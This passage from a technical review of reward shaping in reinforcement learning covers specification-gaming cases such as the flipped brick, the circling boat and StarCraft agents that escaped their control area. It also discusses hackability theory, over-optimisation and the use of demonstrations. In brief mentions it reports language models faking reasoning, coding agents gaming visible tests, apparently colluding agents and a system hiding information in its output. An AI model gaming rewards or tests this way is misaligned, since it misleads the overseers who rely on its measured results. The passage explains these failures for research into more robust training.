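| None of these | 0 to 0.125, rising as the hand nears the brick |

Popov and colleagues used the 3 cm condition as a proxy for a grasp, reasoning that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. While they were developing the reward, however, the arm learned to flip the brick over, which lifts its underside without a grasp. This happened because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

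This case is well known from *Specification gaming*, a 2020 blog post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues. The published reward for grasping is a fixed 0.25 once the brick's underside is above 3 cm, so lifting it further added nothing to that reward. The blog post describes a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that more height earned more reward. In that case, the arm should have tried to put the upturned brick on top of the other one.

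With the published weights, flipping the brick was only a local optimum. A flipped brick earns at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over an episode, while an arm that has stacked the brick by step 50 earns 100 in the remaining steps alone. The 0.25 reward was supposed to make lifting the brick better than leaving it on the table, since lifting leads to stacking. Once flipping earned the same amount with less effort, the agent had no immediate reason to learn to lift.

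Popov and colleagues also saw the arm earn the grasping reward with a grip that made stacking impossible. The height condition was correct in that case, because the brick was in the hand. But a subgoal reward depends only on whether the agent has reached a certain kind of state, and some of those states are useless for the next stage.

### A distance reward that taught the arm to leave the box alone

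Andrychowicz and colleagues solved their three tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck and picking up a box) with a sparse reward and hindsight relabelling. They then tested whether a shaped reward would do better, and replaced the success test with

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

Here |g − s| is the distance between the object and its target before the action, and |g − s′| is the distance after it. The exponent p controls how the reward changes with distance, and λ is 0 or 1. With λ = 0, the arm receives a penalty at every step for the distance that remains. With λ = 1, it receives a reward for how much closer it has just moved the object.

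None of these rewards solved any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling, including the best of them, the negative squared distance (λ = 0, p = 2). Training also failed after Andrychowicz and colleagues rescaled the distances so that the rewards had a similar range to the sparse ones, capped large distances, and added a linear or quadratic term that drew the gripper towards the object.

The invariance theorem does not apply here, because the distance reward replaced the success test instead of adding to it. Even an exact potential-based reward would have been useless on its own, because its total depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every policy.

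Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the distance reward differs greatly from the success criterion, which is whether the object ends up within a certain radius of the target (20 cm in the sliding task). As with the bold and cautious strikes in the section on potentials, the reward can favour a strike that never succeeds. A strike that always stops 30 cm short has an average squared distance of 0.09 m², against 0.5 m² for one that hits the target half the time and otherwise overshoots by 1 m.

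Their other explanation is that the distance reward punishes the arm for moving the box in the wrong direction, which discourages exploration. If a box is 20 cm from its target and the arm leaves it alone, the squared distance stays at 0.04 m². If the arm pushes it 10 cm in a random horizontal direction, the squared distance rises to 0.05 m² on average, because the push adds its own squared length. An arm that cannot yet control the box therefore does better, on average, by not touching it. The sparse reward does not discourage such pushes, since the arm receives −1 whether the box moves or not, unless the box was already on the target.

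In some of the experiments the arm learned not to touch the box. This seems to be a local optimum, at least for pushing, because an arm that delivers the box quickly earns more reward than one that ignores it. But the arm has to practise pushing to discover this, and practising lowers its reward at first.

Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that shaping without knowledge of the task works badly, at least in the simple forms they tried. They accepted that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, but argued that finding it may take almost as much work as programming the behaviour by hand. Their evidence comes from one learning algorithm with small networks. They also noted that successes on hard manipulation tasks, such as Popov and colleagues' stacking, used more complicated rewards.

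### Why paying for progress can reward stopping short

Suppose that a program scores progress on a task from 0 to 1 and the agent's reward at each step is the increase in that score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Unlike the first bicycle reward, this one takes back what the agent earned whenever it loses ground. It also looks almost identical to potential-based shaping, differing only in the missing discount factor. That factor matters, because

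Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, which cannot change the best policy. The remaining term, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), adds a small reward at every step for being in a high-scoring state, whether or not the agent ever finishes. An agent that stays at a score of 0.9 forever collects a total discounted reward of 0.9 from this term.

An arm has to push a plug into a socket. It has reached a progress of 0.9 and has one move left. If that move succeeds, the episode ends. With probability q it fails, the plug falls to the floor, and progress drops to 0 permanently. The arm can also hold still. The table compares the two choices from this point on. Any success reward is worth 1.

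| Training reward | Holding still | Trying the last move | The arm tries if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0 | 1 − q | success is possible at all |
| Raw progress only | 0 | 0.1 − q | q is below 10% |
| Raw progress plus success reward | 0 | 1.1 − 2q | q is below 55% |
| Potential-based shaping plus success reward | −0.9 | 0.1 − q | success is possible at all |

In the second row, success raises progress by 0.1 and failure lowers it by 0.9, so the expected change is 0.1(1 − q) − 0.9q = 0.1 − q. An arm with an 80% chance of completing the task (q = 0.2) would therefore stop and hold the plug in front of the socket. More generally, an arm at progress x stops if the risk of failing the last move exceeds 1 − x, so it accepts less risk the closer it is to finishing.

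In the last row, the potential of the end state is zero, as Grześ's condition requires. Holding still is now penalised by (1 − γ) × 0.9 at every step, which adds up to 0.9. The advantage of trying over holding still is 1 − q, the same as with the success reward alone.

The 10% limit holds only if failure is permanent. If the arm can recover the plug and get back to 0.9 after 20 steps, a failure with γ = 0.98 lowers the return by about 0.3 instead of 0.9, and the limit rises to 25%. Removing the discount does not help when an episode has a fixed length, because the raw progress rewards then add up to the final score minus the initial one. The arm still maximises its final progress, so it still stops at a risk of 10%.

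By the same identity, the failed distance rewards with λ = 0 and λ = 1 rank all policies in the same order. Let Φ = −dᵖ, where d is the distance to the goal. The λ = 0 variant pays Φ(s′), and the λ = 1 variant pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The λ = 1 return therefore equals a constant that depends only on the starting state, plus (1 − γ) times the λ = 0 return. The identity holds here because Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the discount even to the last transition of an episode, so the critic estimated returns as if every episode continued. Switching between the two settings could change how training went but not which policy was best.

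Popov and colleagues had a related problem in their brick-stacking task. Under one version of their reward, the arm did not stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. The size of each reward determines how much risk of dropping the brick is worth taking. Under the published reward, the arm earns almost 0.5 per step if it holds the brick just short of its place, 1 per step if it completes the stack, and at most 0.125 per step if it drops the brick and cannot pick it up again. Trying to complete the stack is therefore worthwhile as long as the risk of dropping the brick is below about 57%. With a stacking reward of 0.6 instead of 1, the limit would have been about 21%.

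### A repair tested on real robots

The stopping-short problem has become more important now that researchers use large models to score progress from camera images. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to do this on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people at work. The model compares images taken before and after a movement and estimates how far the task has advanced or gone backwards. The researchers adapted the model to each new task with a single human demonstration.

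They identified the same fault in the usual way of applying such scores. An agent that receives the increase in estimated progress ends up maximising the discounted sum of its progress scores, and so prefers a safe, nearly finished state to a risky attempt at finishing. They call this the "semantic trap". Their remedy was to put the discount factor back in and add a success reward:

r = r_success + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

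On three real-robot tasks, the full method succeeded 85.0% of the time on average. Without the potential-based form, the average fell to 41.3%, and Tan and colleagues report that the agents reached good-enough states and then stagnated. This is the most direct evidence available that omitting the discount factor can matter on physical robots as well as in theory, though it comes from one group and three tasks.

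In their comparison across ten simulated tasks, agents trained with the shaped reward succeeded 81.0% of the time and those trained with a sparse reward 79.9%. The shaped agents needed 395 attempts to reach 80% of their final success rate, against 560 for the others. Shaping therefore made learning faster and left the final result almost unchanged, as one would expect from the invariance theorem. On eight real-world tasks, the gap in final success was much larger, 95.2% against 68.0%, but the sparse-reward agents there used a different learning algorithm, so shaping may account for only part of the difference.

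Potential-based shaping also relies on a correct success reward. To avoid having a person watch the robot, Tan and colleagues had the program declare success whenever the estimated progress reached 0.95, so the same model supplied both the potential and the success test. An error in the potential can only slow learning. But if the model estimates 0.95 for a plug resting against the socket, the agent receives the full success reward for a failure, and the shaping does not correct the mistake.

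In a separate test on 180 recorded attempts, a third of them near misses, the model judged the outcome correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. It was still wrong about once in 14 attempts, and reinforcement learning tends to steer the agent toward states where such errors earn reward. Tan and colleagues describe an optional safeguard. The program estimates progress once from the starting image and once from the goal image, and gives the result less weight when the two estimates disagree, as they tend to do in unfamiliar situations.

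Their proof sums rewards over infinitely many steps, so Grześ's condition still applies whenever an attempt ends. A nonzero final progress score would bring back some of the distortion.

### The case for hand-made shaping

Despite these failures, hand-made shaping rewards have produced working robot policies for tasks that agents did not learn from the success test alone. For the stacking arm, Popov and colleagues trained ten agents under each version of the reward. With the success test alone, none learned the full task. With an extra reward for grasping, the agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. With another for reaching the brick, they learned to grasp much sooner but still did not learn to stack. Only the complete reward, which also guided the brick towards its place, led to stacking. Training took fewer than 10 million steps, which Popov and colleagues estimated as less than 10 hours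 on 16 robots. The trained stacking policies succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

They also describe an earlier project on real hardware, in which two robots learned to open a door in about two hours. The reward had one term for the distance from the arm's hook to the door handle and another for how far the door was from the desired angle. Neither term has the potential-based form, but for a door that opens in one direction and an arm that cannot easily lose its grip on the handle, there may have been no easier way to collect the reward than to open the door.

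Designers can also test a shaping reward before relying on it by removing its terms one at a time, as Popov and colleagues did, to see which ones the agent needs. They can calculate by hand how much reward the agent would earn by looping, or how much risk it will accept under the chosen weights before it prefers to stop. Watching the agent helps too, since the circling bicycle, the flipped brick and the untouched box were all obvious to anyone who looked. Each would also have scored close to zero on the success test. Such failures waste the designer's time, but they are unlikely to reach a working robot unnoticed. A reward that makes the agent stop short only when the last move is risky is harder to catch, because the agent still completes the easy cases and its success rate looks mediocre rather than close to zero.

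Test results for a shaping reward apply only to the agent and environment tested. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a weaker one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. A shaping reward that worked well with one learner can therefore fail with a stronger one.

Popov and colleagues found that they could drop every shaping term if they started each training episode at a random point along a successful attempt. Rewarded only for success, all their agents learned to stack within 1 million steps, about a tenth of what the complete shaping reward had required. This method requires a person or existing controller that can already do the task. When episodes started only with the brick on the table or already in the hand, the arm learned nothing from the success reward alone.

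### How far the anecdotes generalise

Researchers have shared stories of agents exploiting their rewards for decades, often as jokes, and collections of these stories are the main evidence on how common the problem is. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. The most careful recent collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), contains 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. For 16 of the cases, the people who ran the experiment gave a new first-hand account. It covers unexpected successes as well as failures, and in six cases agents or models exploited the measure they were trained on.

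One of the six closely matches the circling bicycle. In a set of simulated StarCraft II battles, the agents received a reward for damaging enemy units or their shields, which some units regain over time. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the units. They earned a reward for progress and lost nothing when that progress was undone.

The best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% higher than human players. Krakovna and colleagues present this as a failure of shaping. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers had used the game's own score as the reward, as was standard for such games. The mechanism is the same as in a shaping failure, but the case is weak evidence of how often people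 make mistakes when they design a shaping reward for a particular task.

In another case, an agent learning to play Pokémon Red received a reward for screens it had not seen before, to make it explore. It stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new images. The designer fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new. The remaining cases involve a human judge, two agents that appeared to collude against a third, and an image-translation system that hid information in its output. None of the six cases used a hand-made shaping reward for a short goal-reaching task on a robot.

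Dharna and colleagues conclude that most reward functions have exploitable loopholes, and that designers need to test new ones repeatedly and remain suspicious of them even after a great deal of testing. They present this as the experience of practitioners. Their cases cannot show how common loopholes are, because they were chosen for being surprising and people are unlikely to report a shaping reward that worked as planned. A loophole can also be harmless. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right allowed the agent to earn reward by pacing, but walking to the goal still earned more.

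The collection does give good evidence about mechanisms. Agents have exploited rewards that they could collect repeatedly on a simulated bicycle, in a boat race and in a battle game. These agents used different learning algorithms, and the earliest case came almost two decades before the others. Designers have good reason to check for loops in any reward function that adds reward for progress without subtracting it when the progress is lost. Dharna and colleagues add that reading the reward function is not enough to find a loop, because whether one exists also depends on the environment. If the targets in CoastRunners had not reappeared, the boat would have earned nothing by circling under the same scoring rule.

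The StarCraft experiments also show that leaving out shaping does not by itself prevent exploitation. Agents trained without a shaped reward learned to walk out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought the battles for them. Rewards rose, and training appeared to be going well.

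## Over-optimising a shaped reward

The best policy under a misspecified reward is wrong for the task, but most agents never reach it exactly. For them, it matters more how well the training reward ranks the policies they pass through during training. Policies that earn more training reward may succeed more often among weak policies but not among strong ones. In that case, further training of a strong policy raises the training reward while the task reward falls, which is over-optimisation.

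An arm that never touches the box fails from the start, but an over-optimised agent improves at the task for a while, so the designer has good reason to trust the reward and keep training.

### A checkpoint that pays for circling

Suppose an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal with a reward of 10, and the trip takes all 20 steps and earns no other reward. The designer adds a small reward for every step spent close to a checkpoint, which the agent can collect repeatedly by circling, as the simulated bicycle did around its starting point. Without discounting, circling for all 20 steps earns 6 if the added reward is 0.3 per step, so reaching the goal is better, but at 0.6 per step circling earns 12 and the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

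Circling takes precise steering, so a clumsy agent earns the checkpoint reward on only some of its steps. In the table, the checkpoint reward is 0.6 and the agent always chooses the plan that earns more at its current level of skill.

| Circling steps that pay | Chance of reaching the goal if it tries | Return from trying | Return from circling | Success rate at 0.6 | Success rate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
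| 10% | 20% | 2 | 1.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 8 | 6 | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5 | 10.8 | 0% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 12 | 0% | 100% |

At 0.6, the training return rises from 2 to 8, 10.8 and 12, while the success rate rises to 80% and then falls to zero. A designer who plots only the training return would miss this fall.

### When two rewards form a hackable pair

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

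J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. This condition is much weaker than misspecification. Even at 0.3 per step, where the best policy is correct, the training reward and the success test form a hackable pair. An agent that always circles earns 6 and never succeeds. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to go to the goal or stand still earns 5 and succeeds half the time.

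Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. If the set contains all policies, including those that act at random, a pair escapes hackability only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Their argument is short for policies that can remember a coin toss:

1. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Some policy is then best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both.
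2. Mix the two by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Any other policy matches the training return of one mixture, with λ = α, and the task return of another, with λ = β.
4. If α and β differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and both rewards rank policies in the same order.

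Even among nearly optimal policies, an agent that reaches the goal less often can earn more shaped reward. With the checkpoint reward at 0.3, an agent that reaches the goal in 95% of attempts and stands still in the rest earns 9.5 on average, while one that reaches it in 90% and circles in the rest earns 9.6.

The theorem does not apply to potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged when its conditions hold. Other shaping rewards generally change that ranking. The corridor's bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right left the best policy unchanged, but it forms a hackable pair with the task reward.

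The theorem does not imply that such a bonus will do harm. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and consider their definition arguably too strict. It counts reversals of any size. It also counts cases where the behaviour with the higher task reward earns little training reward and is too complex for training ever to find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

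They also proved that a useful unhackable reward generally does exist for a finite set of policies. If the checkpoint example allows only three plans, going to the goal, circling and standing still, they earn 10, 6 and 0 in training at 0.3. Only the first succeeds, so the training reward doesn't reverse the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem, which fails if the policies' visits to states and actions all lie on one line. With only two policies of unequal return, for example, any second reward that separates them either keeps their order or reverses it. The finite case offers limited reassurance about trained agents, because an agent that fails on some attempts behaves much like a mixture of plans.

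### More capable agents under wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse under a wrong reward. They built nine wrong rewards for four simulated environments: highway traffic, social-distancing policy in an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for diabetes. Some gave the right aims the wrong weights, some measured an aim by the wrong quantity, and one measured an aim over too small an area. Pan and colleagues trained agents on each wrong reward and scored them on the true reward, varying the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

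| Environment | Wrong rewards | True reward fell | Fell through a sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one case, a policy controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The aim was a short average commute, but the training reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake. But the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

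Pan and colleagues also varied three kinds of capability besides network size, each in one environment. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward and left the training reward about the same. In the epidemic task, more testing for infections gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. On Riverraid, longer training first raised both the training and true rewards and then lowered the true reward, although varying network size had not lowered it under either of the two training rewards tested there.

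In most cases the two rewards were positively correlated across runs of the same policy, even when the agent was exploiting the difference between them. So a designer who finds that a shaping reward rises and falls with success for a weaker agent cannot assume that it will do so for a stronger one.

These experiments show that the effect exists, but not how often it occurs in practice, because Pan and colleagues deliberately chose wrong rewards. In the insulin case, the training reward measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. This difference is closer to a disagreement about the goal than to a faulty measurement of it. None of the tasks was a short goal-reaching skill.

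### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small, exactly solvable tasks such as gridworlds. They drew a true reward at random, then a series of wrong rewards that moved step by step from the true one towards an unrelated one. They optimised each wrong reward with increasing pressure, from a nearly random policy to the best policy for that reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. These rewards were randomly generated, so the pattern may be more or less common with rewards that people design.

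They also gave a geometric explanation, which describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These numbers make the policy a point in a many-sided solid. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return is how far its point lies in that direction. Training moves the point in the direction of the training reward. Inside the solid, this also raises the true return as long as the directions of the training reward and the true reward are less than 90° apart. When the point reaches a face, it can only slide along that face, which may lower the true return.

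In the checkpoint example, the agent has only 20 steps. A clumsy agent wastes many of them, so it can get better at both circling and travelling to the goal at once. An agent that wastes none can circle more only by spending fewer steps travelling to the goal.

Over-optimisation also occurs in language-model training, where designers add rewards for a suitable length, correct formatting, readable style or progress through a chain of reasoning. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they have fewer parts. For example, a model may learn to insert the transition words of careful reasoning without doing the reasoning. More capable models do not always exploit rewards more, though. *SpecBench* (2026) compared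 coding agents' results on tests they could optimise against with their results on held-out tests, and found smaller gaps for stronger models, although no model's gap reached zero. One possible reason is that a program that does what the user wants also passes the visible tests, whereas in the traffic task the intended behaviour earned less than stopping the car.

### A cleaning agent that covers the dirt

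*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a task in which the training reward and the task reward differ by a known amount. A grid of 25 cells contains four cells of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can cover dirt with a rug, or vacuum it up and carry it to the bin, one load at a time. The task reward is 1 for each load delivered. The training reward is a proxy, a sensor's count of clean-looking cells, up to a maximum of 24. Covering dirt and picking it up each raise the count by 1, but delivering it adds nothing.

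The sensor barely distinguished between two hand-written policies. Over 20 random layouts, one that covered all the dirt reached a count of 24.0 with no deliveries, while one that carried dirt to the bin reached 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries on average.

Osei then trained a DQN agent on one fixed layout for 500 episodes of 40 steps. The training reward was the change in the sensor count plus potential-based shaping for approaching the dirt or, when carrying dirt, the bin. The agent learned to cover dirt and delivered none. Deliveries stayed near zero throughout training, so the training reward was a poor proxy for deliveries from the start, and this was not over-optimisation.

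The repaired agent lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 points if the episode ended while it was carrying a load. Osei calls this a constrained method, although it uses a fixed penalty, which discourages the behaviour without forbidding it.

| Result at the end of training | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Loads delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
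| Load still held at the end | No | Yes |

The last row follows from Osei's own totals, which list one penalised event and no covering for the repaired agent, although the paper states that this agent no longer abandoned loads. The figures for the first agent are also slightly inconsistent. The count rises from 20 to 23, so three cells changed, but the accounting lists a gain of two.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the repaired agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the buffer, and the agent drifted back towards delivering nothing. So the demonstrations mattered a great deal, but Osei reports no run with only the demonstrations or only the penalty.

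More generally, the gain in the sensor count equals deliveries plus penalised events, because every load that leaves the sensor's view ends up covered, delivered or still in the agent's hands. With a penalty of 2, the total reward for an episode, before discounting and shaping, is therefore deliveries minus penalised events. Osei also shows that a hard cap of K penalised events would guarantee that the number of deliveries is at least the sensor gain minus K, but did not train an agent with a cap.

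The identity also shows that this kind of constraint requires the designer to know every way to fool the sensor and be able to detect each one. A program that can detect covering can already tell a covered cell from a clean one, which the sensor could not do.

### Constraints based on the success test

A designer who can run the success test during training can guard against exploits without listing them. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) train two policies side by side. One learns from the shaping reward alone. The other learns from the shaping reward and the task reward together, and is constrained to earn at least as much task return as the first. To enforce this, the method raises the weight on the task reward when the second policy falls behind and lowers it when the second policy is ahead.

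The first test of the constrained method covered 29 simulated robot tasks, most of them two-handed manipulation, and used the carefully engineered shaping rewards that came with the benchmarks. Shaping alone generally beat the task reward alone, so removing the shaping would have been a poor remedy. The constrained policy had a 62% chance of beating shaping alone. In a second test, 12 graduate students wrote their own rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The constrained method clearly beat shaping alone with 9 of the 12 rewards. Its typical score was 0.94, against 0.44 for shaping alone, where 1 is the score reached with the benchmark's own shaping reward. Two of the students' rewards had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

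Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone on the 29 tasks. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice. But the guarantee is about which policies are optimal, so a training run that never finds the best policy does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues also used the engineered shaping reward itself as the potential, and a reward written to be summed over many steps may be a poor estimate of how promising a state is.

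Their method needs a second policy and is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Its constraint is also weak when the policy it refers to performs badly. In the checkpoint example, the policy trained on shaping alone circles and never succeeds, so a circling agent satisfies the constraint. An earlier method, EIPO, compares the agent with a policy trained on the task reward alone. This would rule out circling if that policy had learned to reach the goal, but on hard sparse-reward tasks such a policy often learns nothing.

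### Staying close to a reference policy

Another remedy starts from a reference policy that behaves acceptably and penalises the agent for moving away from it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the training reward and the task reward are correlated over the situations that the reference policy meets. It defines reward hacking as the case where the best policy under the training reward does worse at the task than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

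The penalty can apply to the agent's choice of action in each state, or to how often it visits each combination of state and action. The second is stronger because small differences in action can add up over many steps and take the agent to states the reference never visits. *Correlated Proxies* compared the two in environments based on those of Pan and colleagues. Limiting the drift in visits gave better true reward in every environment. In some of them, limits on action choice were hard to tune so that they prevented hacking without also preventing improvement.

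Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a floor on the improvement in task reward over the reference:

rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards, G is the gain in training reward over the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the visits have drifted, with 0 meaning no drift. Gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. For a correlation of 0.6 and a gain of 1, the floor is positive only while χ² is below about 1.56. With the same gain and a correlation of 0.9, the limit rises to about 5.3. Their method trains the agent against the worst reward that fits the assumed correlation.

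Relying on a reference limits what the agent can learn. The lower bound holds only if the agent stays within situations that the reference reaches at least occasionally, so if the reference arm never lifts a block, the bound doesn't apply to an agent that does. The designer also has to supply the correlation, and measuring it requires the task reward.

### Stopping early

For goal-reaching tasks, the simplest safeguard is to run the success test at regular intervals and keep the policy with the highest success rate. In the checkpoint example, this keeps the agent in the second row of the table, which succeeds 80% of the time. The same agent would have reached 100% with the smaller checkpoint reward, so early stopping prevents the collapse but gives up the skill that further training would have brought. It also doesn't help Osei's first agent, whose success rate never rose. Alternatively,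 annealing the shaping reward lets training continue.

Choosing the best of many noisy measurements also makes a policy look better than it is. If ten saved policies each succeed 80% of the time and the designer tests each one 20 times, the highest score will average about 93%. Scoring the chosen policy only on a fresh set of attempts removes this bias.

Karwowski and colleagues proposed a stopping rule for designers who cannot measure the true reward but can put an upper bound on the angle between it and the training reward. Training stops when the training reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold set by that bound. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. If the designer's bound is too small, the rule can fail completely.

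## How demonstrations are used and how much they speed learning

Most methods that use demonstrations don't change the reward, so the agent has no shaping reward to pursue instead of the goal. How much training a demonstration saves depends on whether the method uses it to train the policy, train the critic, choose starting states or, in some cases, change the reward.

Nair and colleagues combined several of these ways of using demonstrations in one method and then removed them one at a time, so their experiments are a good guide to what each contributes. They trained DDPG with hindsight relabelling, using their 100 virtual-reality recordings per task.

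### Copying first and practising afterwards

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a policy to imitate the demonstrator, which is called cloning, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Cloning works less well on long tasks because each small error takes the policy further from the states the demonstrator visited. Even after Nair and colleagues searched widely for the best network size and learning rate, their cloned policies stacked two blocks in 65% of attempts but three blocks in only 1%.

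Reinforcement learning that started from the cloned policies did no better, again reaching 65% and 1%. The critic caused this, because DDPG adjusts the policy toward actions the critic values more highly. Cloning trains the policy but leaves the critic with random weights, so the early updates push the policy in arbitrary directions. For example, if the cloned policy closes the fingers around a block but the random critic gives a slightly higher value to open fingers, the next updates open the fingers, and the grasp is lost before the critic has learned anything useful. In these experiments the cloned skill disappeared in the first epoch of training.

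Pretraining the critic on stored data also failed when the data did not come from the current policy, probably because the critic had to extrapolate to the actions this policy prefers. Cloning followed by trial and error has since become standard in robotics, so the failure does not rule out the approach, but it shows that the critic needs good initialization as much as the policy does.

### Demonstrations in a second replay buffer

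Demonstrations can also train the critic from a replay buffer. Nair and colleagues stored them in a separate buffer, and each update trained both the critic and the policy on 1,024 transitions from the agent's own experience and 128 from the demonstrations. In Osei's cleaning gridworld, new experience displaced the demonstrations. A separate buffer prevents this by keeping their share of each update fixed.

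The critic can learn from successful recordings, and hindsight relabelling makes failed ones useful too. When a person tried to slide a puck to a target beyond the robot arm's reach, only 7 of the 100 recordings succeeded, but all 100 showed how to slide the puck to wherever it stopped.

Storing the recordings in the buffer was not enough for difficult tasks. An agent that did only this took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks as one that also used the cloning loss described next, and it never completed taller towers.

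### A cloning loss on the actor, and the Q-filter

Instead of cloning once at the start, Nair and colleagues kept a cloning term in the policy update throughout training. On the 128 demonstrated transitions in each batch, they computed the total squared difference between the policy's actions π(sᵢ, gᵢ) and the recorded actions aᵢ,

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ, gᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

and moved the policy's parameters along

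λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L

Here ∇J is the usual direction of improvement estimated from the critic, λ₁ is 0.001 and λ₂ is 1/128. The first term moves the policy towards higher estimated return and the second moves it towards the demonstrator's behaviour. While the critic is still poor, the second term keeps the policy near behaviour that works, a protection that a policy cloned only at the start lacks.

A permanent pull towards the demonstrator also limits how far the agent can surpass them. The Q-filter addresses this by keeping the term for transition i only if

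Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ, gᵢ), gᵢ)

Suppose the critic estimates that the demonstrated action leads to a delivery after 20 steps, a return of about −16.6, and that the policy's own action leads to no delivery, a return of −31.8. The filter then keeps the cloning term. If the policy later learns to deliver the block in 15 steps, for a return of −13.1, the filter drops the term for that state. The cloning term therefore disappears state by state as the agent improves. The filter is only as accurate as the critic's estimates, which are least reliable early in training.

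Without the filter, learning to stack three blocks was slower. A simpler alternative is to reduce the weight of the cloning loss on a schedule. Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) did this in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, starting with a weight of 0.1 and multiplying it by 0.9 every 250 episodes, so that it fell to about a tenth of its initial value after 5,500 episodes.

### The gain on pushing, sliding and picking up

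With the demonstration buffer, the cloning loss and the Q-filter, the agent learned to push a block to a target in about a quarter of the steps that it needed with relabelling alone, and learned sliding in about half. With relabelling alone, the agent never learned to pick up a block and hold it in the air. With demonstrations, it learned this in about a million steps, or six hours of robot time. On all three tasks, the agent with demonstrations finally performed much better than a cloned policy.

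Nair and colleagues measured speedups of 4 and 2 times, though they summarise the gain as an order of magnitude. No ratio can be calculated for a task that the comparison agent never solved. A randomly moving arm often bumps into a block, so the agent soon has useful pushes to learn from through relabelling, and demonstrations merely shorten the process. A grasp almost never happens by accident, so demonstrations supply examples the agent would otherwise lack.

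### Stacking up to six blocks

In a harder test, the agent had to build a tower at a given place, with 50 steps allowed per block moved. The first block started in position, so a tower of six required five pick-and-place movements in 250 steps. Under the sparse reward, the agent received a reward only when the whole tower stood. Under the "step" reward, it received −1 plus one for each block in place. The table gives success rates for the method described so far, the same method with some episodes starting from demonstrated states, and three baselines. Dashes mark combinations with no reported result.

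| Tower and reward | Full method | Plus demonstrated starts | Cloning | Relabelling alone | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
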